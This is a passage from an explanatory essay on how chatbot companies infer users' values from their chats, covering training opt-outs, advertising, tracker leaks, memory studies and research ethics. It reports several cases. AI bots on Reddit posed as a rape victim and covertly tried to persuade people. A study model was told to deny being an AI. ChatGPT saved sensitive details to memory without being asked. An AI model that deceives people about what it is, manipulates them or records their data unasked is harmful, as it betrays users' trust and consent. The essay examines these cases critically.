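A collection of remarks can be quite good evidence of someone's party, even though a single remark is weak evidence. But the method relies partly on associations. The models were more confident about words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", which have acquired political connotations. Such associations can lead to a correct guess about someone's party without any evidence of why they support it. The method also works worst for unusual people. If most people who write like Denise oppose rent caps, the model will tend to predict that she does too.

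Yun and colleagues' experiment is a rare direct test of values inferred from chatbot conversations. On a six-point scale, the model's answers to the values questionnaire matched the participants' answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The 64% figure can be misleading, as these four values show. The last column shows kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, weighted to give partial credit for near misses.

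| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| A secure and stable society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's answers about freedom of thought were usually close, probably because most participants rated it highly, but they barely distinguished participants who valued it more from those who valued it less. Its answers about humility did this much better, although fewer of them were close. A company that wants to know how Denise differs from other users needs the agreement shown in the last column. The figures for individual values could easily change in a larger study, since this one had only 20 participants. Their average age was 23, and they came from the researchers' networks and their contacts.

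Other studies ask users whether an inference about them is right, which is a weaker test. The man whose interest in national security the model had underestimated began to doubt his own answer after reading its explanation. Vague descriptions are also easy to accept. A rating form in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a chatbot's description of someone's political views as "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making", which few people of any party would reject. In a more careful response on the same form, the chatbot declines to guess because the person hasn't mentioned politics.

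Chatbots may be less likely to decline to guess about a user's values than about other traits. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) had 15 Japanese users ask ChatGPT to list the facts they had told it and what it inferred from them, with "Not applicable" as a permitted answer. One version of the chatbot declined to guess where 7 of the users came from and the gender of 6. It inferred values for all 15, although it found no stated facts about the values of 5 of them. Users can disprove a wrong guess about their birthplace much more easily than one about their values.

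None of these studies tested whether an inferred value lasts or predicts what someone does later, and Matšenas and colleagues list repeat testing as future work. With users' consent, a chatbot company could infer their values from one month of chats and again from chats six months later, then ask what they had signed, joined or voted for in the meantime. The most useful evidence about Denise would be a conversation about rent when hers wasn't going up, but she may never have a reason to start one.

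## What users can see, refuse and correct

Denise could settle some of these doubts herself if she knew the entry "favours rent control" existed and had a way to open it. She could then confirm it, delete it, or explain that she had only been angry about one letter. If she didn't want the company to write such entries at all, she would also need a way to refuse. In late 2026, her options depended on which company ran the bot and what kind of record the entry was in.

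### Refusing to help train the next model

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. The opt-out covers only new conversations, so if a user opted out in April, OpenAI could still train on their chats from March. Users can also choose a Temporary Chat, which stays out of training, memory and their chat history.

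OpenAI trains on chats from business accounts only if the organisation opts in. If Denise used the garden centre's business account to write to her landlord, her chat would be excluded from training by default, whereas at home she has to find the setting and opt out.

Until it changed its terms in 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a notice from a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the new terms, Anthropic may train on these chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving users a choice. That is partly fair, because a pop-up asked existing users to decide, and after 8 October 2025 they couldn't continue without answering. They had at least seen the question, whereas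 many users may never read a clause in a long policy. But people who open a chatbot to get something done may click whatever closes the pop-up.

Anthropic stores chats for up to five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. Users can change this choice later, and Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation for future training.

Opting out has exceptions. ConductAtlas, another site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic still uses conversations flagged for safety review and anything the user has reported to it, for example through its feedback buttons. Someone who has opted out and then taps the thumbs-up on a reply may therefore be giving Anthropic that exchange for training. Denise probably means her hearts as praise, and would be surprised if they also let a company train on her conversations.

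For Google and Meta, the evidence is older: King and colleagues' finding that both seemed to train on consumer chats by default.

Users also have to keep up with policy changes. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven rounds of changes between December 2024 and July 2026. Most were minor, but the one in autumn 2025 reversed the default on training. The latest round added a description of the data Anthropic collects from people who choose to join its studies, surveys or interviews.

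### Chats that help choose advertisements

Meta went further than the others by using chats for advertising without letting people refuse. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, to help choose the advertisements and other content people see on its apps. Christy Harris, a privacy manager at the company, gave the example of someone who asks about a family holiday and then sees travel videos and hotel advertisements. Meta began notifying users on 7 October. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reported that the only way to avoid this use of their chats was to stop using Meta AI.

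Harris also said that people already assumed Meta was doing this. Some probably did, but an opt-out would have shown how many of them were content with it.

Meta initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta says it also doesn't use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views to choose advertisements. To exclude those subjects, its software has to recognise them. Denise's remark that a rent cap is common sense is a political view, but she made it in the middle of a complaint about money, and software could easily classify it as household budgeting. She would have no way to tell how the software had classified it. Meta said the advertisements would not appear inside the chats, so she might see one for cheap storage units on Instagram and never connect it with what she had said about her landlord.

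The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that chatbots might next nudge people to reveal things that make them easier to target. Roytburg's report contains no evidence that Meta AI does this, but the experiments with data-gathering bots suggest that such nudging would work, and Meta now has a financial reason to want the information.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The labeled ads appear below replies for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that they are matched to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. In August, OpenAI announced an expansion to 31 European countries. By the end of that month, the ads were available in more than 40 countries and were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in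 expanding access to AI* (2026).

That announcement also tells marketers that chats are valuable because people explain to ChatGPT what they want to do, "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". Someone who types "flats to rent" into a search engine reveals an interest, but Denise might tell ChatGPT that she can't afford more than she pays now and won't move further from her mother, which is much closer to stating her preferences.

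ChatGPT's users have more ways to refuse than Meta AI's. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that users can turn off personalisation, after which only the current conversation and basics such as general location and language affect which advertisements they see. Free users can remove advertisements by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation, or by paying for a more expensive plan. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, although this relies on the same kind of sorting as Meta's exemption.

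Personalised advertisements were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that where personalised advertisements haven't started, OpenAI will ask people to opt in first. But *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (PPC Land) notes that when OpenAI emailed European users about the coming advertisements, it didn't publish the amended privacy policy at the same time. The new *Europe privacy policy* (2026) is dated Monday 24 August, the day the advertisements were due to start.

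OpenAI says that advertisers never receive anyone's chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* quotes a sentence added to the US policy in April 2026 that lets advertisers tell OpenAI what a user has bought from them. The Keyword, a news site, reports that OpenAI also shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, and that free users have to switch marketing cookies off if they don't want them. This sharing doesn't break the promise about conversations, but it would probably surprise a user who had read only that promise.

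### Other companies that receive chats

Even if a user chooses the right settings with the chatbot company, parts of their conversations may still reach other companies through trackers, which are scripts those companies have on the chatbot's website to measure visitors or advertising. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens, apparently without anyone having planned it.

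Suppose Denise signs up for a chatbot in her browser. A tracker on the page may read her email address from the form. She then asks for help with her letter, and the chatbot names the conversation something like "Letter to landlord about rent rise", which the website also uses as the page title. The tracker sends its owner the page titles from every site that includes it, so it would collect headlines from a newspaper's site but collects a summary of Denise's problem from this one.

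In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues tested this on 42 chatbot websites. They typed prepared messages, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and searched the outgoing traffic for those exact words and for the titles the chatbots created.

| What the website sent to trackers | General chatbots (25 tested) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 |
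| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 |
| Conversation titles and the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Both of these to the same company | 8 | 7 |

In total, 21 sites leaked titles and nine leaked messages. The leaked messages included a test message about anxiety and trouble sleeping. On 15 sites, a single company received both the conversation and the email address, so it could in principle have linked the subject to a known person. For six of the eight general chatbots in the last row, the conversation and email address arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier, which would make linking them easy. Google was the most frequent recipient.

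ChatGPT was one of the 21. Its site sent conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, but OpenAI had removed the trackers by the second set of tests. Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were not on the list, but the audit counted only transfers to other companies. Google can learn what people ask Gemini, and Meta what people ask Meta AI, without such a transfer.

The researchers ran a few sessions per site, all on the web and from the United States, and accepted every cookie request. The results show what data left the browser but not what the recipients did with it. A company that receives page titles may never look at them, or may use them only to count visits.

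*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, IMDEA Networks, September 2026) examined phone apps as well as websites across nine leading services, and looked at whether refusing cookies helps. It found 44 outside organisations, and every product had at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed parts of conversations, including titles, messages, screenshots and web addresses.

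Cookie choices did matter, since some trackers became active only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. A leaked web address can reveal more than a leaked title, because several services gave conversations a permanent address that anyone could open without logging in. A tracker that had the address could therefore read the whole conversation. Oliveira and colleagues reported the problems to the companies and to European data protection authorities.

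This means a company Denise has never heard of could infer that she is short of money or at odds with her landlord. Neither study found that anyone had done this. If anyone did, she couldn't use the chatbot's settings page to find or correct the inference.

### Memories that users can open

A chatbot's memory is the record that users can inspect most easily. It is a list of short notes about a person that the chatbot consults in later conversations. ChatGPT's users can read and delete these notes, but they seldom ask for them.

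In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people in Europe and the United States had downloaded and donated. They found 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the person seemed to ask ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request.

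The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases like "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some with unusual wording. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 memory updates. It contrasts this with OpenAI's assurance to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". OpenAI's documentation does disclose that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request. Users' control is mostly limited to deleting entries after they are saved, which users can do only if they think to check.

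Some entries seem to conflict with OpenAI's rules. The company says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues used a language model to label the entries, and it found the categories of data that European law protects most strictly in 7% of them, or about 144. Users made only 84 detectable requests to save anything, so ChatGPT must have saved at least about 60 of these entries without being asked. This estimate is rough, because the model's labels for personal data agreed with those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Health was the most common sensitive subject, and 35% of participants had health information in memory.

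About half of the entries in ChatGPT's memory (52%) described something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, including preferences and goals, and 11% recorded a belief. The researchers counted values as beliefs, along with people's views of themselves and of how the world works, so only some of the roughly 117 belief entries, out of 2,050 in total, would be about values. ChatGPT's memory would therefore be more likely to record that Denise wants her Saturdays free than that she thinks nobody should lose a home for a landlord's profit.

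### How accurate the memories are

Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful, and their summary cites a figure of 84%. This is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories, not the share of entries that are true. When the researchers compared entries only with what the person had written in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%. Word overlap is also a crude test, since "User hates bands like Nirvana" shares most of its words with "I love bands like Nirvana".

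Their other test is more informative. A language model read each entry alongside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it:

- 77% repeated or paraphrased what the person had said.
- 14% followed logically from it.
- 5% had weak support.
- 4% had none.

The 65 people had about 32 entries each, of which about three on average had weak support or none. Some of these may have been correct, because they came from files that the person had uploaded and the judging model couldn't see. Others went well beyond what the person had said. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That's a sensible guess, but the person might have been making a playlist for somebody else.

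Both tests compare the entries with the chats. Nobody asked the participants whether the entries were true of them, so an entry that repeated a user's role-play or exaggeration would still have scored well. Users could check their own entries for accuracy, because each entry is in plain language and concerns one person.

### Labels and models that users can't open

A company can also keep what it has learned outside memory, such as in a reward model, the model in RLHF that predicts how much people will like a reply. If Denise used ChatGPT, the records based on her chats could include the following.

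| Record | Can she see it? | What can she do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Yes, in her history | Delete it |
| A memory, such as "User rents her home" | Yes, in the settings | Delete or update it |
| The topics that OpenAI uses to choose her advertisements | Yes, where advertising controls are available | Clear them, along with her advertising history |
| Her message's category in OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT | No | Nothing now; opting out of training or deleting the chat beforehand would have kept it out |
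| A reward model or chatbot trained on her chats | No | Opt out before OpenAI uses them |

OpenAI shows users the advertising topics, which are labels that software has inferred, much like "favours rent control". The company can evidently display inferences, and it has chosen to do so for advertising, where people expect some controls. None of the settings described in its pages on training and advertising shows users the labels from its research.

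A reward model would be much harder to show to Denise, even if a company wanted to. It consists of a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts slightly in response to examples from many people. If her "shorter" helped teach the model that people like brief letters, the model would contain no entry about her that someone could delete to remove her influence. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, and Anthropic says it keeps deleted conversations out of future training, which leaves existing models unchanged.

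The records that Denise can correct therefore mainly affect the replies and advertisements she gets. A mistaken belief about what users in general want could affect everyone who talks to the next model, and she can't see it.

### What regulators can find out

Regulators can demand information from companies that users can't demand themselves. In September 2025 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Its questions included how they process what users write, how they make money from users' engagement, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

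The FTC's orders provide some oversight of how companies infer users' values, but it is limited. The inquiry is mainly about harm to children and teenagers. None of the published questions is specifically about what the companies infer about people's opinions or values, though answers to the one about processing users' messages might include some of this. The FTC used a power that allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies send their answers to the agency, which didn't promise in its announcement to publish them. Neither Anthropic nor the company behind Replika was on the list of recipients.

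On 30 October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and children's groups wrote to the FTC, arguing that Meta's advertising plan was unfair and deceptive and asking the agency to suspend it during an investigation. *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the groups, describes the letter. The groups also asked the agency to enforce its existing settlements with Meta, make the company disclose its risk assessments, and publish the results of its investigation. The disclosures would have helped outsiders most, because they could have checked Meta's account of sensitive topics against more than its press statements.

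European regulators have stronger laws to work with, but their approach to advertising in chatbots was still unclear three days before ChatGPT's ads launched in Europe, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

### What European law lets people demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The memory study depended on this right. Participants requested their ChatGPT data and gave it to the researchers, who found the memories by searching for messages ChatGPT had sent to its own memory tool. The files also contained the participants' conversations and any ratings they had given. OpenAI did not have to approve the study or choose what to publish.

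This is probably the best existing way for outsiders to check what a chatbot has recorded about people, although it depends on volunteers. The participants came from a site that recruits people for research, and each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. People with something embarrassing in their chat history may well have not volunteered.

The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected. This works well for a wrong birthplace, but Denise would probably find it harder to prove that "puts free time above money" is inaccurate, because she once offered to give up pay to keep her Saturdays free.

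People have an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's European policy of June 2026 included this right, along with a right to withdraw consent where the company relies on consent. People can also object to some other uses, but a company can continue if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests.

All these rights apply to data about an identifiable person. Once a company has combined its labels into a statistic such as "54% of our users favour rent caps", the GDPR gives Denise no right to see how the company calculated it, even if it counted her wrongly.

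### Checking a claim about all users

If a company announced that 54% of its users favour rent caps, readers would need the kind of detail pollsters publish about their methods. The company would have to disclose the instructions it gave the labelling model, which users and chats it left out, and how many people the figure was based on. Readers would also need to know how often the labels differed from a human's reading of the same chat, and how often they differed from what users said when asked.

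OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of this about their large studies of ChatGPT and Claude, including whom they excluded and how often human reviewers agreed with the labels, so disclosure is possible. But the companies chose which studies to publish, and outsiders can't relabel the same chats, whereas they could often reanalyse a pollster's data. Releasing the chats would be a poor solution, because what people write can often identify them even after software has removed their names.

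A company could instead invite a random sample of users to review the labels based on their own chats and mark the wrong ones. An outside organisation would choose the sample and publish the results. Yun and colleagues did something similar when they let 20 people read and dispute a model's account of their values. A company with a billion users could ask a few thousand of them, and would also learn how many were unhappy that the labels existed.

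## Whether it is ethical to use the conversations

Suppose the company never leaks Denise's chats, never uses them to sell her anything, and correctly counts her as a supporter of rent caps. She might still feel wronged if she found out that it had studied her opinions. If a guest reads someone's diary, most people would think the owner has a right to be angry, even if she never suffers for it.

The main argument against using chats in this way has two premises and a conclusion:

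1. Studying people's values requires their informed consent.
2. Accepting a product's terms of service is not informed consent to such a study.
3. Therefore a company that relies on its terms to study users' values wrongs those users, even if nobody comes to harm.

The first premise draws heavily on the Belmont Report, a statement of research ethics that an American national commission issued in 1979. *Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's online copy, sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Researchers fail to respect people if, without compelling reasons, they withhold information that those people need to make a considered decision. Harm comes under beneficence, so a study can fail to respect people without harming them.

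### Is product improvement research?

A company could reply that it is improving a product, not doing research on people. American regulations make a similar distinction. The Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". If a company notices that Denise and others keep asking for shorter letters and adjusts its bot, it has mainly learned something about the bot. Similarly, a restaurant doesn't ask diners for consent to notice which dishes they leave half-eaten.

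This reply fits studies of values less well. When a company publishes a catalogue of the values people express in hundreds of thousands of chats, it offers knowledge about people, and other researchers will use it that way. The Belmont Report contrasts research with "practice", meaning work designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client. Remembering that Denise likes short letters might count as practice, but using her remark about the election to decide how the next model discusses politics would not, because that isn't for her in particular. The commission's general rule is that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. But the commission was thinking mainly of medicine and the behavioural sciences, and in a footnote it declined to make policy on social experiments.

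The Common Rule doesn't generally bind a private company that spends its own money, so the distinction often makes no legal difference. It shouldn't make much moral difference either, because Denise's situation is the same whether the analyst who studies her opinions writes an academic paper or a slide for an internal meeting.

### When a review board can waive consent

Even in research, consent is not an absolute requirement. Universities and hospitals have institutional review boards, committees that approve research on people, and the Common Rule lets a board waive consent if it finds and documents that all five of these conditions hold:

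1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information or biospecimens (samples such as blood), researchers could not practicably carry it out without using them in an identifiable format.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects or their legal representatives will receive additional pertinent information after taking part.

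"Minimal risk" means that the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) describes boards that generally waive consent for a preliminary look at hospital patients' files if the files aren't particularly sensitive, the researcher protects confidentiality, and asking everyone would make the study impracticable. Chat logs resemble those files in some ways, but a chatbot company would have trouble showing that asking is impracticable. Former patients may have moved or died, whereas the company can ask its users whenever they open the app. When Anthropic changed its training terms, it made existing users answer a pop-up before they could continue, which suggests that asking is practicable.

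The fourth condition is also difficult. The Emory University review board's guidance, *Waiver of Consent*, includes the question of whether the people concerned would object if they knew about the waiver. Many users might, since Tran and colleagues' respondents gave low ratings to having their chats shared. People might mind less if a company only counted opinions and kept the chats to itself.

Researchers may not need a waiver, because the Common Rule exempts the reuse of private information if they record it in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, don't contact the people and don't try to re-identify them. If the rule applied to the company, anonymous totals from a system like Clio might well qualify for this exemption, but a label such as "favours rent control" attached to Denise's account would not.

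The first premise is too strong, because accepted research ethics permits some studies without consent. But when a study needs a waiver of consent, someone other than the researcher decides whether to grant it. A review board has at least five members, including at least one with no other tie to the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in reviewing a project. A company that decides for itself not to ask for consent has no such check. A board also can't waive consent for storing or reusing someone's identifiable data in research if that person has already refused broad consent to those uses. A more defensible premise would be that studying the values of identifiable people requires either their consent or an independent decision that consent is unnecessary.

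### What users agree to when they accept the terms

Users know that a company stores their chats, because they can scroll up and see last week's conversation. The company could raise this against the second premise, but knowing that a record exists is different from agreeing to every use of it. Denise knows that her doctor keeps notes, but she would be astonished if the surgery used them to study its patients' politics.

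The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a theory that explains Denise's reaction. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum argues that information given in one setting stays subject to that setting's rules. In the fuller version of the theory, the rules cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes between them. When Denise complains about her rent to a companion bot, she is both the subject and the sender, and she expects sympathy. If a company analyst later studies the complaint, the recipient and the terms have both changed, so a promise not to share chats with outsiders doesn't answer this objection.

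The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors, because chatbots are too new to have settled rules. Denise might think of her bot as a friend, a diary or a shop assistant, each of which comes with different expectations. Nissenbaum also accepts that a new use can be better than the old rules if it serves the purposes of the setting. Studying chats to help a bot recognise when someone is in danger might pass that test, but using people's health questions to choose advertisements, which worried Privacy International in *From chatbots to adbots* (2024), probably would not. However, the purpose of sharing made no detectable difference to Tran and colleagues' respondents, which is some evidence against the idea that people judge each purpose separately.

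Terms of service also compare badly with the Belmont Report's three elements of consent, which are information, comprehension and voluntariness. The terms may contain the information, but few companies check that anyone has understood it. Agreement is less voluntary if the only way to refuse is to give up the product, as with Meta's use of AI chats for advertising. The Common Rule requires a consent form for a particular study to begin with a concise account of the main reasons for and against taking part, and to state that people who refuse won't lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to.

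A defender of the terms could appeal to broad consent, which the Common Rule allows for reusing private information in studies that nobody has planned yet. Denise could agree once and never hear about the individual studies. But the company would have to describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect them, and tell her what information researchers might use and for how long. Unless it was going to give her details of each study, it would also have to warn her that some might be studies she would have refused. A clause that permits "any purpose", like those in Linky's and Nomi's policies, falls far short of this standard. A company could meet it, so the second premise is true of ordinary terms but not of every possible agreement.

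### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook relied on its terms when it tested whether emotions spread between users. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University varied what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. For one group, software hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another it hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user, but it stayed on the friend's own page. For control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

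People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers counted the words with software, so they read none of the posts.

The paper, published in 2014, described users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as "constituting informed consent for this research". Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on digital research, lists two main objections to the study, that people had agreed only to the standard terms and that there had been no meaningful outside ethics review. Cornell's board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Verma (2014), the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook did not have to follow the Common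 Rule, but expressed concern that the company may not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

The Facebook experiment supports the second premise, since hardly anyone who accepted a data policy would have expected an experiment on their mood. It also fits the idea that a study can wrong people without harming them, because the average effect was tiny, though an average can't rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people. But Facebook changed what its users saw, while counting opinions in old chats changes nothing for the people who wrote them. The experiment is closer to a company giving its chatbot two personalities to see which one gets users to say more.

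### Would people accept the same thing untested?

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people are often too hard on experiments like Facebook's. In an A/B test, a company gives some users version A and others version B and compares the results. Meyer (2015) argues that running such a test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing A on everyone. The "A/B illusion" is the tendency to be suspicious of the test but not of the untested change. Meyer told Nautilus that nobody had called for a federal investigation when Facebook launched its platform, but "people freaked out" once it randomised what they saw.

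Researchers disagree about how general this reaction is. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, defend the finding that people rate an experiment below the policies it compares. They were responding to Mazar and colleagues, who had reproduced the original result but concluded from six modified versions that it was neither general nor robust. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* describes research by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn in which hidden company experiments sometimes didn't bother people and sometimes made them furious. They argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst thing it does to anyone.

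Meyer's argument works well for the length of Denise's letters. If a company may shorten everyone's letters because a manager likes them that way, it can hardly be worse to find out first what users want. The argument is weaker for values. People who object to a test but accept the same change untested could resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both. The argument also covers only tests of things that a company could fairly do to everybody. Most people would reject a product that gave every customer a friend who was secretly polling them, so they can consistently object to a trial of one.

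### Invented people on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment is even harder to defend in this way. Its researchers tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments from 34 accounts without saying so. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 comments, some from bots posing as a rape victim or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity or experience in the first person.

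The researchers also used a model to guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the bots could tailor some of their arguments. They falsely told the model in its instructions that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

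The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. In a defence quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university called the risks minimal, but its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

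The moderators objected that the Zurich team had manipulated people without asking first. They had no objection to research as such and had helped with earlier studies. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. By that standard, reading old chats is less serious than trying to influence people in live ones. But the Reddit posts OpenAI used were public, and Denise thought she was writing in private.

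### A friend that takes notes

Denise, unlike the people on the forum, knows she is talking to a bot, but the bot can still mislead her about why it is asking. If she asked why it wanted to know whether she votes, and it replied that it was just curious when the company had scheduled the question for a study, that reply would be a lie on the company's behalf. The Belmont Report allows some studies to withhold information but requires truthful answers to direct questions about the research. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* points out that we can ask another human what they want and judge their motives, which is much harder with a program.

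Even a study with ethical approval can conflict with this requirement. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 36 volunteers agreed to a study of how people form relationships online, without knowing that one of their two partners was a language model. An ethics board approved the deception, judging that the risks were no greater than in everyday online messaging and that no honest alternative would work. The volunteers learned the truth at the end and could delete their data. But the model was instructed to deny being an AI if asked, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to answer truthfully.

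Pollsters who belong to AAPOR promise not to sell, raise funds or campaign under the guise of research. AAPOR's *Condemned Survey Practices* explains that fundraising in this way takes unfair advantage of most people's willingness to cooperate. Netanyahu's campaign bot did something similar when it asked people about the issues and later recruited them as canvassers. With a companion bot that conducts research under the guise of friendship, the research is what is disguised, but the bot takes advantage of people's goodwill in much the same way, and they may have more goodwill towards a friend than towards a pollster. If the company also used the answers to choose advertisements, it would be both disguising its research and using it to sell to people.

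### Groups that are harmed and people who are left out

Individual consent does not protect other people whom a study may affect. Suppose Denise and thousands of other tenants agree to let the company count their opinions, and the company then sells landlords a report showing that tenants in her town rarely move out after a 10% rent rise. Even though the report names nobody, landlords could use it to raise the rents of people who refused to take part or had never heard of the app.

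Ordinary ethical review might miss this harm too. Under the Common Rule, a review board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it considers. A company that copied university procedure exactly could therefore approve the landlords' report. Someone would have to consider the affected group separately, perhaps by consulting a tenants' association. In the Zurich case, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum itself, because its members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The university's ethics committee has since said it intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

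There is also a serious argument for using the conversations, which is that they can include people who would not volunteer for a study. Someone who works two jobs and hangs up on pollsters may still ask a chatbot for help. If the company learned only from volunteers, its next model might suit those with time to volunteer and serve this person badly. The Belmont Report's principle of justice concerns who receives the benefits of research as well as who bears its burdens, so a company has some reason to want everyone's views represented.

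This benefit could justify a small risk to users, but they still have a right to choose. The commission accepted that other people's interests can sometimes justify the risks of a study, "so long as the subjects' rights have been protected". The benefit also depends on whether the company uses the results to improve the model for people who avoid surveys or to find better ways to sell them things. Only the first is a good reason to study their chats. Chat logs also leave out people who have never used the product, who may be the ones it serves worst.

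### Whether asking would spoil the data

If Denise knew that an analyst would read her view of rent caps, she might tone it down or try to sound well informed. CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, lists a threat to the scientific validity of the results as one reason that asking for consent can be "not practicable". This reason gives a company a better case for a waiver than the inconvenience of contacting its users does.

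Under the Belmont Report, researchers may withhold information from subjects only if doing so is truly necessary for the study, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to explain the study afterwards, when appropriate, and to share the results. The commission that wrote the report also warned against confusing disclosure that would invalidate a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the researcher. In most studies of chats, the company could announce that it was studying people's opinions that month without mentioning its interest in rent. Denise would then know that the study existed but not which of her remarks mattered.

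Even an experiment about persuasion can work when participants know they are in it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI, and were warned that the information might be inaccurate. The AI could still persuade them, and the researchers corrected the false claims before those participants left. This weakens the Zurich team's claim that its study required secrecy, although people who sign up for an experiment may not argue as they would on Reddit.

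### Designs that ask, and what they cost

Companies could meet most of these objections with methods that already exist. Each one makes the research slower, smaller or less natural.

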